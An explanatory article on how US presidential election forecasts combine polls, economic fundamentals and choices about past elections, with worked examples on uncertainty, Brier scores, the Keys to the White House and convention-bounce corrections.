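# How priors and past elections shape election forecasts, and whether models with fewer assumptions do better

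## What goes into a presidential forecast

A statistical election forecast estimates how likely each possible result of an upcoming election is. The forecaster combines this year's polls with beliefs, drawn from earlier elections, about how the economy affects votes, how much opinion shifts during a campaign, and how far polls tend to miss. In the United States, the practice began among academics. By the early 1980s, political scientists such as Steven Rosenstone were predicting presidential votes from economic and political conditions, but the public took little notice until the very close election of 2000. News websites then began to publish polling averages, and in 2008 the analyst Nate Silver built a state-by-state average at his site FiveThirtyEight. He and other aggregators called about 49 of the 50 states correctly.

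Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who has helped build several of these models, attributes that success mostly to the polls, which happened to be nearly right that year. Gelman (2025) writes in *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* that polls overstated Republican support in 2012 and Democratic support in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Past elections are the main evidence of how far polls miss, but they can mislead. In *Polling averages and political forecasts*, Gelman (2024) describes a model he built with the political scientist Gary King for the 1992 election. It gave Bill Clinton an implausibly high chance of carrying Texas because it credited southern candidates with a home-region bonus that no longer worked as well. Gelman also explains that a forecaster who ignores past elections and treats today's polling average as a prediction is assuming that opinion will not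 move before the election and that the polls are right. The dispute over simpler models is therefore partly about which assumptions to make openly.

### A sum over states

Americans do not choose their president by a national popular vote. Each state has a number of electors, 538 in all including three for Washington, D.C., and a candidate needs 270. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the statewide winner, according to the National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes*. Those two give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. That makes 56 separate contests, and a candidate's total is a weighted sum over them:

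electoral votes = Σ (electors at stake in contest *s*) × (1 if the candidate wins *s*, 0 if not)

An extra point of support in Pennsylvania can win a candidate the state's 19 electors, but an extra point in California, which has 54, adds no electors if the state was already safe. A candidate can therefore win more votes nationally and still lose the election, as happened in 2000, in 2016 and three times in the 1800s, according to the US government's *Electoral College* guide.

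Forecasters usually calculate the odds by simulation. The computer draws a vote share for every state, adds up each candidate's electoral votes, records who reached 270 and starts again. If a candidate wins 657 of 1,000 simulations, the forecast gives them a 65.7% chance of winning.

Within each draw, the states have to move together to some degree. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that swings from one election to the next are highly correlated across states, and that the states' positions relative to one another usually change little. A forecast of the national vote therefore largely determines the forecast of the Electoral College. In a close election, however, small departures from a uniform swing can decide the result, as they did in 2016.

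### Polls and fundamentals

Polls are the more familiar of the two main inputs. National polls pick up swings in opinion, and state polls show how support varies by state. Each poll has sampling error, which comes from chance in who is sampled and shrinks as a forecaster averages more polls. Averaging cannot remove shared polling error, which affects many pollsters at once. If supporters of one candidate are less willing to answer surveys, every firm that fails to correct for this will miss in the same direction. Polls are typically off by around 3 points, which is more than enough to get a close election wrong, though Gelman considers that accuracy impressive given how hard it is to reach voters.

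The other input is the fundamentals, which are predictors other than voting-intention polls, such as economic growth, the president's approval rating, incumbency and past votes. They are available before the campaign has properly begun, and Gelman argues that forecasters can come close to the result using them alone.

Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025) describe *The Economist*'s forecasting model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*. The model first predicts the incumbent party's national vote from economic growth in the second quarter of the election year, presidential approval in June and past presidential results. It then uses each state's lean relative to the country at the previous election to turn that national prediction into 51 state predictions, and adjusts them using state and national polls from about March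 onward. Data on the race, education, age, density and religion of the states' populations help determine which states' predictions move together.

Most forecasters use this same information, and Gelman (2024), in *Tough choices in election forecasting*, a seminar talk that October, gave this as the reason their predictions are similar. But they sometimes differ. In July 2024, when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate, *The Economist* gave Donald Trump about a 75% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him about 50%, even though their polling averages were almost identical. The arithmetic that turns a vote share into a probability helps explain how this can happen.

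### From vote share to win probability

Forecasters mostly work with the two-party vote share, a major party's percentage of the votes cast for the two major parties. Suppose a model expects a candidate to get 51.5% of it. That number alone gives no odds. The forecaster also needs a standard deviation, a measure of how far the result is likely to land from the expected value. If the uncertainty follows the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation and about 95% within two. The chance of winning is then

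P(win) = Φ((expected share − share needed to win) / standard deviation)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With 50% needed and a standard deviation of 1 point, the candidate is 1.5 standard deviations clear of defeat and has a 93% chance. A standard deviation of 2 points makes it 77%, and 3 points 69%. The expected vote has not changed at all.

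The share of the national two-party vote needed to win the Electoral College can differ from 50%. For 2020, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues used 51.7% as the approximate share Biden needed, because his votes were less efficiently spread across the states. The table applies the formula to both 50% and 51.7%.

| Standard deviation | Expects 51.5%, needs 50% | Expects 51.5%, needs 51.7% | Expects 54%, needs 51.7% |
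|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 93% | 42% | 99% |
| 2 points | 77% | 46% | 87% |
| 3 points | 69% | 47% | 78% |

Greater uncertainty lowers the favourite's chance of winning and raises the underdog's, moving both toward 50%. A cautious forecaster and a confident one can therefore publish very different odds from the same polls.

Gelman guessed that much of the July 2024 gap arose because FiveThirtyEight allowed for larger swings in opinion before November than *The Economist* did. That cannot explain the whole gap, because Biden was behind in the polls and needed slightly more than half the national vote. Under the formula, more uncertainty moves a trailing candidate's chance of winning closer to 50% but never all the way there. Something must also have moved the centre of the forecast, most likely the fundamentals, which favoured an incumbent with a growing economy.

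Gelman (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, reported that *The Economist*'s forecast that month gave the Republicans a 3-in-4 chance of victory with an expected vote share of just 51%. The model left about 2.5 points of uncertainty about national polling bias even on election day. With that as the standard deviation and 50% as the threshold for winning, a 51% expected share gives only a 66% chance of victory. A 75% chance requires a threshold of about 49.3%, which fits the belief that the Republicans had an edge in the Electoral College.

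When a race is close, small changes in the forecast vote share also produce large changes in the chance of winning. Gelman (2012), in *Is it meaningful to talk about a probability of 65.7%*, took an expected share of 50.55% for Barack Obama and assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives a 64% chance of winning the popular vote. Moving the expected share by a tenth of a point changes that chance by about 2.5 points. Nobody can measure opinion to a tenth of a point, so the decimal in "65.7%" carries no information. Readers also confuse the chance of winning with vote share, so they can mistake a 60% chance, which is close to a coin flip, for 60% of the vote, which is a landslide.

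### Prior and posterior

Most of the models discussed so far are Bayesian or close to it. A prior is a probability distribution for some quantity before this year's polls are taken into account. Its centre is the best guess, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is. Updating the prior with the polls produces the posterior, whose centre generally lies between the prior's best guess and the polls' estimate, nearer to whichever is more precise.

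*The Economist*'s model takes its prior for the Election Day vote from the fundamentals. In 2016 that prior implied a fairly close race, while the polls showed Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, well ahead. The model's forecast depended on how much weight its builders had given each.

Besides its prior for the vote, the same model has a prior centred on zero for the polls' bias in each state, and another for how far opinion drifts from day to day. A model without fundamentals still needs assumptions about both.

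### Scoring a forecast

Some critics doubt that a probability means anything for an event that will happen only once. In 2012 Jeffrey Friedman argued to Gelman that presidential elections are not identical balls drawn from an urn. Gelman answered that people make decisions that depend on who wins, much as a business plans around next year's oil price, and that a probability is a sensible way to express what they know. This is a reason to use probabilities, but one needs a record of many forecasts to show that a particular forecaster's probabilities are good.

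A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Democrats won 9 of the 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, so a forecaster who gave them a 45% chance every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have shown which elections they were more likely to win.

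Forecasts also get better Brier scores when they separate likely winners from likely losers. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecast gave Biden an 89% chance. He won, so it scores (0.89 − 1)² = 0.012. Had he lost, it would have scored 0.89² = 0.79. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the one who always said 45% would have averaged 0.2475, which is barely better.

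The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap achieves this. If a candidate's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21. Bluffing with 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those given here.)

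### How many elections there are

Presidential forecasters get one result every four years, and most past elections are of little use to them. Jack Pitney counted the usable ones in *The problem with predicting presidential elections*, a December 2015 column for The Christian Science Monitor. There had been 57 presidential elections by then. The first nine lack a reliable popular vote count, which left 48. Gallup began its presidential polls in 1936, which left 20 elections with polling. Many models also need economic data that do not exist for elections before 1948, which left 17. For instance, the official quarterly tables of economic output go back only to 1947, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Quick Guide* (2020). The elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 have since raised the total from 17 to 20.

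Twenty elections is a generous count, because a model that follows opinion state by state needs frequent state polls, which far fewer elections have. *The Economist*'s team tested its 2020 model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 campaigns, and its 2024 model on those of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Forecasters' public records are hardly longer. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) credited the oldest probabilistic forecaster with four elections, starting in 2008, and the 2024 election made it five. As their title suggests, telling skill from luck on such a short record takes a very long time.

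State results only partly make up for the small number of past elections, because polling errors tend to be similar across states. If polls overstate support for one party in Wisconsin, they are likely to overstate it in Michigan that year too. Including the states also gives a model more to estimate. Fifty states and the District of Columbia make 1,275 pairs, each with its own degree of correlation, and no one can reliably estimate that many correlations from 20 elections, let alone from three.

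More polling also cannot reveal an error that all pollsters share. If they all overstate a candidate by 2 points, their polls agree with one another just as well as if they were all correct. Han and colleagues note that, in their own model, polls from a single campaign cannot identify the size of an error common to the whole cycle. The model assumes that this error averages zero, and the builders choose how far from zero it might plausibly be. They also had to choose how far opinion can drift in the months before the vote. For 2024, Gelman reports, they picked a value that seemed high enough to allow plausible changes while still giving early polls some weight.

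Those are judgments by people who know the history well but have few past elections to work from. Which beliefs must a modeller supply because the data are too limited, and how much does each one change the odds?

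## Predicting the vote from the economy and the incumbent's standing

Voters tend to keep the president's party in office when the economy is growing and the president is popular, and they tire of a party that has governed for a long time. To use these tendencies, a forecaster has to decide how many points of the vote an extra point of economic growth is worth, mainly from past election results.

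Most forecasters use linear regression. They record the vote and a few predictors for each past election, and assume that the vote equals a constant plus each predictor multiplied by a fixed number, its coefficient. They then find the constant and coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual votes. Putting this year's predictors into the equation gives a forecast, which can serve as the centre of a prior for the vote.

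### The Time for Change model

Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, published the first version of one of the best-known forecasting equations in 1988. It uses the president's net approval in early summer (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove), annualised economic growth in the second quarter, and how long the president's party has held the White House. The last of these gives the model its name, Time for Change. Abramowitz (2024) reports in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election* that, since the Second World War, parties seeking a second straight term have won seven of nine elections, while parties that had governed for two terms or more have won two of ten.

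The 2024 version predicts the incumbent party's lead in the two-party vote:

lead = a + b₁ × (net approval) + b₂ × (second-quarter growth) + b₃ × (1 after one term in office, 0 after more)

Abramowitz estimated the constant *a* and the three coefficients from the 18 elections between 1948 and 2016. His estimate of b₃ was almost 8 points. A candidate who gains a point of vote share takes it from the opponent, so the lead grows by 2 points. An 8-point increase in the lead therefore equals a 4-point gain in vote share.

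For 2024, Abramowitz entered a net approval of −18 for Joe Biden, economic growth of 2.8%, and a 1 to indicate that the president's party had held the White House for one term. The equation predicted that Kamala Harris would lead by 2.6 points, or 51.3% of the two-party vote. The single-term bonus added almost 8 points, so without it Harris would have trailed by a little over 5. The predicted lead therefore depended on giving Harris the full bonus, even though she was not the sitting president.

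Harris lost the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so the equation overestimated her margin by about 4 points and her vote share by about 2. A companion equation predicted 281 electoral votes for her, but she won 226. Abramowitz had warned that the predicted lead was much smaller than the equation's standard error, and that the safest prediction was a close race.

### How certain the forecast should be

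The 2024 equation explains 86% of the variance in the popular vote, meaning that its squared errors add up to 14% of what they would be if one predicted the average result every time. *The Gamble*, a book about the 2012 election, estimates that economic growth alone explains about 40%. The full equation also correctly predicts the popular-vote winner in 16 of its 18 elections, with an average error of 3.0 points in the lead.

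These figures describe how well the equation fits the elections Abramowitz used to estimate its coefficients. A new election is harder to predict. The equation leaves out candidates, campaigns and events that affect the vote, so it would make errors even if its coefficients were exactly right. Estimating four coefficients from 18 elections adds further error, because a slightly different set of elections would give different values. In *Will Time for Change Mean Time for Trump?*, Abramowitz (2016) reported that the equation explained 90% of the variance in the vote across the 17 elections from 1948 to 2012, after adjusting for the number of predictors. With one more election in the data, the figure was 86%.

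The standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression forecast combines both problems:

standard deviation of forecast = s × √(1 + h)

Here *s* is the typical size of the leftover error, and *h* measures how unusual this year's predictors are compared with those of past elections. The average of *h* across the elections in the data is the number of estimated coefficients, including the constant, divided by the number of elections.

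Emory University (2004) published a version of the model that predicted 53.7% of the two-party vote for George W. Bush in 2004, with a standard error of 2.0 points. If those 2.0 points cover only the leftover error, a 95% interval based on them alone extends about 3.9 points either side of the forecast. With four coefficients and 14 elections, *h* is typically 0.29, which raises the standard deviation to 2.3 points. The leftover error is also estimated from few elections, so statisticians replace the normal curve with a *t* distribution, which gives more weight to large misses. With both adjustments, the interval extends about 5.1 points either side.

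Even this assumes that the forecaster picked the right variables. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argued that most forecasts of this type overstate how much can be learned from past elections, because they generally ignore uncertainty about the coefficients, the choice of variables, and how popular votes become electoral votes. Their Bayesian model of state results from 1952 to 2012 allowed for all three. For predictors of typical strength, they found that a 95% interval should extend about 7 points on either side of the forecast nationally and about 10 points in a single state.

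| What the interval allows for | 95% interval for Bush in 2004 | Chance of winning the popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover error only | 49.8% to 57.6% | 97% |
| Leftover error and uncertain coefficients | 48.6% to 58.8% | 93% |
| Lauderdale and Linzer's 7 points | 46.7% to 60.7% | 85% |

The forecast is the same in every row, but Bush's chance of losing the popular vote rises from 3% to 15%. The last row is approximate because Lauderdale and Linzer's figure is for typical predictors, not Abramowitz's specifically. Bush won 51.2%, which is inside all three intervals, so the result doesn't show which width was right.

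A very unusual year makes *h* much larger. According to the Center for Politics (2020), the economy shrank at an annualised rate of 33% in the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic shut businesses. If each point of growth were worth half a point of vote share, an equation that extended this relationship to 2020 would have taken more than 16 points from Donald Trump. Abramowitz left 2020 out of the data for the 2024 version, reasoning that voters would not have blamed Trump for the collapse as they would in normal times. That seems sensible, but it is a judgment about voters that no regression on earlier elections could have supplied. Because 2020 was left out, the 86% figure does not cover the election that the equation was least able to handle.

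### Choosing the variables

Political scientists broadly agree that a good economy helps the president's party, but they agree much less about how to measure one. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, lists rising output, rising household income and falling unemployment as possible measures, and points out that theory rarely favours one over another. There have also been too few elections for the data to settle the choice. Equally defensible equations can therefore give very different forecasts.

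A forecaster who tries many variables and keeps those that fit best will find some that fit by luck. With 18 elections, a variable that has nothing to do with voting has a 1-in-20 chance of appearing to explain at least 22% of the variance in the results. Someone who tries 20 such variables can expect to find one that does. Adding it to the model will improve the fit to past elections but make the next forecast worse, a problem known as overfitting.

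Forecasters also revise their equations. The Yale economist Ray Fair first used an equation to predict the 1980 election, and PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* notes that it has been revised several times since. Abramowitz changed the Time for Change model for 2012 by adding a variable for the growing polarisation of the electorate, which cut the incumbent's advantage nearly in half, according to Emory University's *President Obama on top in first election forecast* (2012). The American Prospect reported that the new version predicted that Barack Obama would win between 50.2% and 50.8% of the two-party vote, depending on economic growth.

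If the advantage was worth about 4 points of vote share, as in the 2024 version, the change lowered Obama's forecast by about 2 points, from roughly 52.5% to 50.5%. Obama won 52.0%, so the simpler equation would probably have been closer. By 2016, Abramowitz had gone back to three predictors. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast of 50.5% gives Obama a 60% chance of winning the popular vote, compared with 89% for a forecast of 52.5%.

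Other forecasters that year expected Obama to lose. Douglas Hibbs's Bread and Peace model, which relies on income growth and war deaths, predicted 47.5% of the vote for him in the summer and 46.6% in late October. In *The Bread and Peace Model*, Hibbs used an early vote count to calculate a miss of 4 to 5 points, or about two of the model's standard errors. A miss that large should happen about once in 20 elections if the standard error is right. Under Lauderdale and Linzer's wider interval, a miss of 4.5 points is only about 1.3 standard deviations, which is not surprising.

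Only seven of the 12 regression forecasts for 2012 that Linzer reviews had Obama winning. Two gave him a 10% or 11% chance. A 10% forecast for an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Linzer attributes such low probabilities to models not accounting for uncertainty about coefficients and variables. None of the 12 models had a way to correct itself as Election Day approached.

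### Averaging many equations

One response is to fit many reasonable equations and average them. The political scientists Larry Bartels and John Zaller did this after the 2000 election. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaw in the Anointment* reports that their colleagues' published forecasts gave Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, between 52.8% and 60.3% of the two-party vote. He won 50.2%. Many observers blamed Gore's campaign for wasting a strong economy.

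Bartels and Zaller disagreed in a 2001 article, quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Fundamentals models for presidential elections* (2012). They combined 48 regression models and found that the economic and political conditions implied a close popular vote. They wrote that there was "simply nothing special about the 2000 election outcome to be explained". If they were right, the forecasters erred by relying on particular equations, and the voters behaved much as usual.

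But averaging does not help much when every equation errs in the same direction. According to *The 2000 U.S. Presidential Election*, seven forecasters who presented their predictions two months before the vote all overestimated Gore, giving him 56% on average, nearly 6 points too high. Bartels and Zaller covered a much wider range of equations, so the errors had more chance to cancel out. They also knew the result when they chose which equations to include, so their average is better evidence about why forecasts disagree than about how well averaging would have predicted the election.

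Campbell notes in *Taking Stock of the Forecasts of the 2000 Presidential Election* that six of the seven models were essentially unchanged from 1996, so bad revisions don't explain why they did much worse in 2000.

### Silver's criticism and the replies

In March 2012 Nate Silver compared the forecasts that economists and political scientists had published over the previous 16 years with the results. He concluded that models based only on fundamentals had "almost no predictive power at all", even though some of their builders claimed to explain as much as 90% of the vote. Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters*, a blog post that defends his analysis, reports that the forecasts in it explained less than 4% of the variance in the results. Silver later added that guessing an even split every time would have been more accurate.

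Silver's test was fairer than the model builders' own figures because it used predictions made before the elections. But it covered only five elections, from 1992 to 2008, and all the forecasts for a given election shared one outcome. With five independent results, even a true correlation above 0.8 between forecast and outcome could easily produce a figure as low as Silver's. His evidence is too thin to show that fundamentals are useless. It is much stronger against the claims of precision, since a model with a standard error of 2 points should hardly ever miss by 6.

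The political scientist John Sides replied to Silver in Good Authority's *How I Think About Presidential Elections Forecasts* (2012). He accepted several of Silver's criticisms but argued that the models rarely pick the wrong winner, so they would not often mislead an ordinary reader. The blogger Wendy Wonk (2012) reports that he put their accuracy at 85%.

Picking the winner is a lenient test, however. In 2000, all seven models had Gore ahead in the popular vote, and he narrowly won it, but they missed his vote share by 2.6 to 10.1 points. Results on this test also depend heavily on how close the elections are. Only 7 of the 12 forecasts for 2012, which came out after this exchange, picked the winner.

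Jonathan Bernstein, another political scientist, objected that Silver had grouped good models with bad ones. In *Notes on a Nerdfight* (2012), on A Plain Blog About Politics, he agreed that some authors, or at least their publicists, had made careless claims. But in *Fun With Forecast Models* (2012), on the same blog, he argued that the three strongest models in Silver's collection had done quite well, and he thought this was more than cherry-picking. With only five elections to judge by, though, some models would look strong by chance, and a forecaster in 1992 would not have known which ones to trust.

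Matthew Dickinson, a political scientist at Middlebury College, defended the models on different grounds in *Dickinson and Silver Take Two* (2012). He wrote that political scientists predict elections mainly to test their explanations of why people vote as they do, and that they often learn more when a forecast is wrong. A model based on polls can be accurate without explaining anything. Silver doubted that one could separate prediction from explanation so neatly, since poor predictions are a reason to question the explanation.

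Dickinson's argument is a good reason to keep building these models, but it does not make their forecasts more certain. Silver also used fundamentals. His 2012 model started from the assumption that a weak economy hurts the president, and let the polls override that assumption by Election Day. So the disagreement was mostly about how much to trust the fundamentals, or in Bayesian terms, how wide the prior should be.

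### Using the states for more data

A forecaster can get far more data by predicting each state separately, as Hummel and Rothschild did in *Fundamental Models for Forecasting Elections* for the ten presidential elections from 1972 to 2008. Their equation predicts the Democrat's share of the two-party vote in each state from information available by mid-June, without polls on how people intend to vote.

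Past results are the most useful predictor. If a state was 1 point more Democratic than the country at the previous election, the equation adds 0.68 points to the Democratic forecast there, and the same lean two elections ago adds 0.11. An extra point of growth in the state's personal income adds 0.26 points to the forecast for the president's party. The equation also uses presidential approval, the candidates' home states, the voting records of the state's senators, and changes in the state legislature at the last midterm elections.

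Hummel and Rothschild tested the model by leaving out one election at a time, re-estimating the coefficients from the others and predicting the missing one. In this out-of-sample test of the coefficients, the predictions were noticeably worse than the in-sample fit.

| Measure | Fit to all elections | Each election left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss in a state's vote share | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
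| States with the right winner | 90% | 86% |
| Brier score for state winners | 0.067 | 0.115 |

Part of the decline comes from variables that describe a single election. For example, the equation has a term for Southern states in 1976, when a Southern Democrat was running. The term improves the fit to 1976, but its coefficient can't be estimated from any other election. Hummel and Rothschild therefore regard the results for 1980 to 2008 as a better guide. In those elections, the average error was 3.6 points and the equation got 88% of states right.

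They also used the test to choose variables. National economic growth fitted the past results well but made the out-of-sample predictions worse, because it overlapped so much with presidential approval and state income. They left it out, although many national models depend on it. Choosing variables this way guards against overfitting, but it also makes the predictions look slightly more accurate than they are, because the same elections were used to choose the variables and to test the predictions.

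State results provide information about how states differ from one another, but much less about the national vote. Approval and the party in power have the same value in every state in a given year, so 500 state results contain only ten observations of each. Hummel and Rothschild found that their equation explained about 94% of the variation between years and 79% of the variation among states within a year. The 94% is less impressive than it looks because several of the predictors vary mainly from year to year, and there are only ten years to fit.

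Such estimates are unsettled. For example, Abramowitz's 2024 equation gives a party defending the White House after more than one term a penalty of nearly 4 points of vote share, while Hummel and Rothschild estimate about 1.6 points. They use different elections and other predictors, so neither figure is simply wrong, but a forecaster has to use one or the other, and the gap between them is larger than the winner's margin in many elections.

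### The 2024 forecasts

Before the 2024 election, the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a dozen presidential forecasts, which split almost evenly on whether Harris or Trump would win the popular vote. Of the eight that predicted the Electoral College, five had Trump winning and three had Harris. Taken together, the forecasts pointed to Trump winning the election without getting more votes than Harris, but he won both the Electoral College and the popular vote.

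Two of the forecasts that favored Harris used polls. *A Dynamic Forecast* (Lindsay and Allen, 2024) combined state polls with the previous election's results and gave her a 57% chance of winning. *The PollyVote forecast for the 2024 US presidential election* (Graefe, 2024) averaged polls, models, people's expectations about who would win, and naive forecasts. The journal also published a state-level model that used presidential approval, economic conditions and past results, and gave Trump slightly less than a 75% chance. The table also includes Abramowitz's forecast, which appeared elsewhere.

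| Forecast | Harris's two-party share | Miss | Electoral College forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval and economy model | 49.7% | 0.5 points | Trump favoured |
| Graefe | 50.8% | 1.6 points | Harris, 276 votes |
| Abramowitz | 51.3% | 2.1 points | Harris, 281 votes |
| Lindsay and Allen | about 51.9% | 2.7 points | Harris, 289 votes |
| Result | 49.2% | | Trump, 312 votes |

All four misses were small compared with those in 2000, and all four forecasts were too favourable to Harris. One election is not enough to show that the most accurate forecast used the best method. The forecasts also differ in their other inputs, so not all of the range in the table comes from the choice of fundamentals.

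The state approval and economy model and Abramowitz's model are more comparable, because both use presidential approval and economic conditions and neither uses polls of voting intentions. Their forecasts still differ by 1.6 points. If each forecast were the centre of a prior with a standard deviation of 2 points, Harris's chance of winning the popular vote would be 44% under one and 74% under the other. The choice of equation matters less with a wider prior. With the standard deviation of about 3.6 points that Lauderdale and Linzer's interval implies, the chances would be 47% and 64%.

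## Choosing which past elections count as similar

A forecaster who fits one equation to every election since 1948 assumes that Harry Truman's voters and Donald Trump's responded to the economy in much the same way. Other forecasters rely more openly on similarities to past elections. Some match the whole election to earlier ones and expect the same kind of result, while others borrow a single pattern, such as the rise in the polls that often follows a party convention. Nearly all forecasters have to choose which years to use when estimating how much opinion can change between summer and November.

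A past election used as a guide is a historical analogue, and the set of past cases that supplies the starting estimate is a reference class. A narrower class holds elections that are more like the present one, but fewer of them. Kamala Harris, for example, was a sitting vice president when she ran in 2024. Between 1960 and 2000, four sitting vice presidents won their party's nomination: Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey, George H. W. Bush and Al Gore. Only Bush won the presidency while still vice president, which suggests a 25% chance of winning. Bush and Gore both won the popular vote, which suggests a 50% chance of winning that. If only Democrats count, the last to win the presidency was Martin Van Buren in 1836, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lots of tumult and little bounce this election year*. All of these classes are tiny, and none is obviously the right one.

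### The Keys to the White House

The best-known attempt to match whole elections is a 1981 paper by Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Soviet geophysicist who worked on earthquake prediction. The paper applied pattern recognition, a technique for sorting cases into types, to the presidential elections from 1860 to 1980. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok treated an election that the party in power won as a period of stability and one that it lost as an earthquake, then looked for conditions that came before each (KCUR, 2012).

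They started with nearly 200 yes-or-no questions. According to INFORMS (2012), a professional association for operations research, the method picks the question that most improves the predictions, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. Lichtman's system, the Keys to the White House, has thirteen statements, which he worded so that "true" always favours the party in power:

- The party holds more House seats after the midterms than it did after the previous midterms.
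- Its nominee faced no serious contest for the nomination.
- Its nominee is the sitting president.
- There is no significant third-party campaign.
- The economy is not in recession during the campaign.
- Economic growth per person over the term at least matches the average of the previous two terms.
- The administration has made major changes to national policy.
- There has been no sustained social unrest.
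- There has been no major scandal.
- There has been no major failure abroad.
- There has been a major success abroad.
- The party's nominee is charismatic or a national hero.
- The challenger is neither.

If six or more statements are false, the rule predicts that the party in power will lose. Every statement counts equally, so a recession counts the same as a dull candidate. The rule also gives no probability, so a party with six false statements gets the same forecast as one with ten.

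Some of the answers are plain facts, but others depend on who is scoring. INFORMS (2020) reports that Lichtman found seven false statements for Trump in 2020. One concerned charisma. He reasoned that great enthusiasm among 40% of voters does not qualify, and that a candidate needs wider appeal, as Ronald Reagan and the two Roosevelts had. If he had judged Trump charismatic, the count would have dropped to six, and one more change from false to true would have reversed the prediction.

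The rule also treats 160 years of elections as one reference class. *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (Flinn, 1984), an early online summary, reports the paper's conclusion that the conditions favouring the party in power had not changed since Lincoln's time. This is a bold claim, since the period includes the Civil War, votes for women and television, and the main evidence for it is that the rule fits the past results.

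### How many rules would fit by chance

The Keys fit all 31 elections from 1860 to 1980. To judge how impressive that is, suppose a coin toss had decided every answer to the 200 questions. There are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 13 questions from 200, and each choice gives its own six-false rule.

With coin-toss answers, the chance of five or fewer false statements out of 13 is 29%. A random rule therefore predicts a win for the party in power 29% of the time and a loss 71% of the time. The party in power actually won the popular vote in 18 of the 31 elections and lost it in 13. The chance that one random rule gets them all right is

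0.29¹⁸ × 0.71¹³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹²

or about 1 in 400 billion. But with 9 × 10¹⁹ rules to choose from, around 220 million would fit every election perfectly, on average, without containing any information about politics.

Lichtman and Keilis-Borok did not choose their questions at random. Recessions and unpopular wars plainly hurt the party in power, so some of the fit is surely real. The calculation shows only that a perfect fit is weak evidence when there are so many questions to choose from. Flinn's summary also describes a harder check, in which the method predicted the elections one at a time and failed on only two, getting 1908 wrong and giving no clear answer for 1912. This is more persuasive, but if the two men picked the questions knowing every result, the check would still make the rule look better than it is.

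The elections since 1980 are a fairer test. Wikipedia's *The Keys to the White House* credits Lichtman with predicting every winner from 1984 to 2020 except in 2000, when he predicted a win for Gore. INFORMS (2008) says the Keys predict the winner of the popular vote, which would make 2000 a success but 2016 a miss, because he predicted a Trump victory and Hillary Clinton won more votes. Either standard, applied consistently, gives him nine correct predictions out of ten through 2020. In 2024 he predicted that Harris would win, but she lost both the popular vote and the Electoral College, so his record is now nine out of eleven.

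Tossing a coin for each of the eleven elections would get at least nine right about 3% of the time. But some of the elections were easy to call, such as Reagan's landslide in 1984. Someone who was sure of four and tossed a coin for the other seven would get at least nine right 23% of the time. The rule makes each prediction with certainty, so each miss gets a Brier score of 1. Two misses in eleven average 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The Keys therefore probably contain some information, but much less than their perfect fit to 31 elections suggests.

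### Borrowing a pattern: the convention bounce

A forecaster can also assume much less similarity between elections and use only one pattern from past ones. For example, a nominee usually rises in the polls after several days of favourable coverage of the party's summer convention, then loses some of the gain. Nate Silver's model therefore subtracts an expected bounce from polls conducted around that time, and phases out the correction as the bounce is expected to fade.

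The size of the correction depends on which conventions a forecaster looks at. In Gallup's polls, Nixon rose from 33% to 45% around the 1960 convention, and Gerald Ford rose from 27% to 36% in 1976, according to Rasmussen Reports' *How the Convention Ball Bounces*. Bounces have shrunk since then. Silver and his colleague Eli McKown-Dawson put the average bounce at 7.2 points for 1976 to 2000 and 1.8 points for 2004 to 2020, the Washington Examiner reports. The political scientist Thomas Holbrook found a similar decline, from 6.2 points in 1984 to 1996 to 2.4 points in 2000 to 2012, according to the National Constitution Center. Fewer people watch conventions now, and fewer voters are willing to change sides.

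For 2024, Silver used an expected bounce of about 2 points. Harris led Trump by 2.3 points in his national average before the Democratic convention in August, so an ordinary bounce would have taken her lead above 4. On August 27 it was 3.8, and Political Wire's *Harris Would Be Clear Favorite If Election Held Today* (2024) quotes Silver explaining that anything below 4 or 4.5 would tend to hurt her in the forecast. By September 1 her lead was 3.5 points. The model subtracted the expected bounce, which left her with a lead of 1.5, smaller than before the convention even though her polls had improved.

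The formula from the first section shows how much this matters. The table assumes a standard deviation of 3 points in vote share and leaves out the fundamentals.

| Expected bounce | Harris's lead after the correction | Chance of winning the popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 72% |
| 2 points, as in Silver's model | 1.5 points | 60% |
| 7.2 points, the 1976–2000 average | −3.7 points | 27% |

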